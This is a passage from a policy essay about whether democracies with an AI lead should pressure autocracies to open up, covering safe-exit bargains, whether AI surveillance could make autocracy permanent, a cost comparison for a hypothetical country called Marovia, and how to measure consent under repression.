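These bargains can deny victims justice and leave the old elite with a veto. Chile didn't remove its old elite's veto until 2005. The bargains have also become harder for foreigners to guarantee. British police arrested Pinochet in London in 1998, and the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found that leaders responsible for atrocities have since been about one-sixth as likely as other leaders to go into exile. He found no such gap before the arrest. Rulers who can't retire safely abroad have more reason to keep fighting.

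### What a country with an AI lead could supply

An AI lead would help with the parts of these safeguards that depend on money, information or technical skill.

| Safeguard | What an outside power could offer | What has to come from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Later elections | Peacekeepers, close monitoring of disarmament, and patience about the date | Agreement on who governs until the vote |
| Stronger institutions | Training, funds and AI tools for short-staffed courts and ministries | Officials who obey rulings, and owners who leave editors alone |
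| Democracy aid | Money, observers and checks on the count | Civic groups that can use the money and survive a backlash |
| Regional membership | Entry to a club of democracies, with access to AI as a benefit | Leaders and voters who want to join |
| Safe exits | Asylum and a promise not to prosecute | An amnesty that courts and later governments will respect |

Most of these safeguards work by making promises believable, which an AI lead makes easier in one way and harder in another. A powerful outsider could detect a hidden arms depot and punish whichever side broke the agreement. But nobody could make the outsider keep its own promises, and the larger its lead, the less a retiring general could do if the outsider broke them. A coalition could reduce this problem by having a country that the old elite trusts provide part of the guarantee. The United States also reduced its own ability to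 help when it dismantled USAID in 2025.

### Is AI making autocracy permanent?

Preparation is less attractive if an autocracy that could open up today will be impossible to change in ten years. Autocracies have usually ended eventually. In a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright reported that 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017. At that rate, very roughly 3% a year, a typical regime would have about a one-in-five chance of surviving fifty years. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.5%, the chance would be nearly four in five.

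The same article reported that the regimes that survived had used more digital repression than those that fell. Strong regimes can afford more technology, however, so their strength may explain both the repression and the survival. *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of Chinese cities by Martin Beraja and colleagues, offers better evidence that AI itself matters. Local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. Afterward, weather that normally brings out protesters produced less unrest in places that had bought more. The study measured the effect on protest, though, so it can't show whether the technology would save the national government in a crisis.

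Newer evidence mostly shows that governments are adopting AI, not how well it works. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts used to promote and debug a tool for scanning Western social media for protests about China and sending reports to the Chinese authorities. In *The Party's AI* (December 2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute described China's use of AI in censorship, policing, courts and prisons, and its work on language models that could monitor what Uyghurs and Tibetans write. Such tools should make surveillance cheaper, and language models can read far more messages than human censors can.

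There are also reasons to doubt that AI will make autocracies permanent, since it can't stop a ruler from aging and may not stop insiders from overthrowing him. Milan Svolik, a political scientist, counted 303 autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed only about a tenth. AI that identifies protesters does little to stop a coup by a defense minister. The ruler could use AI to watch the minister too, but then whoever ran the AI would be in a good position to seize power.

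China's surveillance did not stop protests against Covid restrictions from spreading to many cities in November 2022, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. But the police used phone records to find some of the protesters, and the regime was never close to falling. Another reply is that censorship spoils the data an autocrat's AI learns from. People who hide their opinions from the police also keep them out of that data, so the ruler may be confident in a wrong picture of his country.

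None of these replies fully answers Amodei's fear that armed machines will obey when soldiers would refuse. No government has yet had an army of such machines, so we can learn little from past collapses about how long a regime with one would last. The present evidence supports the claim that AI makes protest harder, but it doesn't show that an autocracy's chance to change will disappear by a particular date.

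How much this should worry someone who favors waiting depends on what else waiting buys. Suppose that Marovia would face a 30% chance of a major war if it opened up now, but only a 10% chance if it first spent ten years building institutions. Let *L* be the chance that AI makes its regime permanent during those ten years, and let *K* be how bad that would be, where a major war counts as 1. Waiting is better if

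*L* × *K* + (1 − *L*) × 0.1 < 0.3

| How bad permanent autocracy is, compared with a major war | Waiting is better if *L* is below |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 50% |
| Equally bad | 22% |
| Twice as bad | 11% |

Ten more years of ordinary repression would lower these thresholds. But the comparison assumes that an autocrat will use the ten years to build institutions, which Carothers would doubt, and that pressure now would succeed. A failed attempt would probably make the ruler tighten his control and buy more surveillance, which would raise *L*. Without intervening in Marovia's politics, outsiders can also lower *L* by refusing to sell it the systems that would make the regime permanent.

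### Three courses

The options are roughly to press for change now, to offer benefits while institutions grow, or to leave other countries' internal politics alone. Each depends on different assumptions.

| Course | Risk of a transition | Durability of autocracy | Consent of the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press now | Low, or worth running | AI will soon make change much harder | They want change enough to accept the danger |
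| Offer benefits while institutions grow | Preparation lowers it | Change will still be possible in ten or twenty years | They can decide later, with better information |
| Leave internal politics alone | High, or not for foreigners to impose | Autocracies will change by themselves, or others can live with them | Only they can start a change |

Pressing an autocrat now makes most sense to someone who thinks the opportunity is closing, but the autocrat's growing strength is a reason for urgency only if pressure is likely to work. Outsiders' past attempts to change regimes give little reason for confidence that it will, and a government with good surveillance is a harder target than most of the governments they tried to change.

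Offering benefits has the lowest immediate risk of war, but it may strengthen the ruler. Better hospitals could make him popular, and a general-purpose AI system could help his police. A coalition could supply finished medicines instead of the AI models used to design them, or tie larger benefits to the small steps Carothers suggests, such as local elections. The more the conditions threaten the ruler, though, the less likely he is to accept them.

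A democracy can leave an autocracy's internal politics alone without being indifferent or disarming. Mansfield and Snyder point out in *Prone to Violence* that Israel became much safer by making peace with Egypt under Anwar Sadat, an autocrat whose regime it never tried to replace. They think ordinary diplomacy can often keep the peace between democracies and autocracies. But this course leaves people under repressive rule, and their grandchildren may live under it too if AI makes such rule permanent.

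Consent is the hardest of the three to establish, because people in an autocracy can't safely say what they want. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this in China in a 2024 study. When they asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party. They then used a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones. They estimated support by comparing the answers of groups whose lists did and did not include the sensitive statement. This method put support between 50% and 70%, and they think even that may be too high.

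So the usual surveys greatly overstate the party's support, but the study gives no sign that a large majority wants it gone. People who oppose a government may still not want foreigners to bring it down, and someone who wants free elections might refuse to accept a one-in-ten chance of civil war to get them. In South Africa, the African National Congress and prominent church leaders called for sanctions, so foreign governments had some basis for saying that the people sanctions would hurt had asked for them. But surveys in the 1980s gave conflicting estimates of how many Black South Africans wanted sanctions. A one-party state allows no comparable organization to speak for the public. Taiwanese or Ukrainians, who might suffer most if a transition next door went wrong, would also have no say in it.
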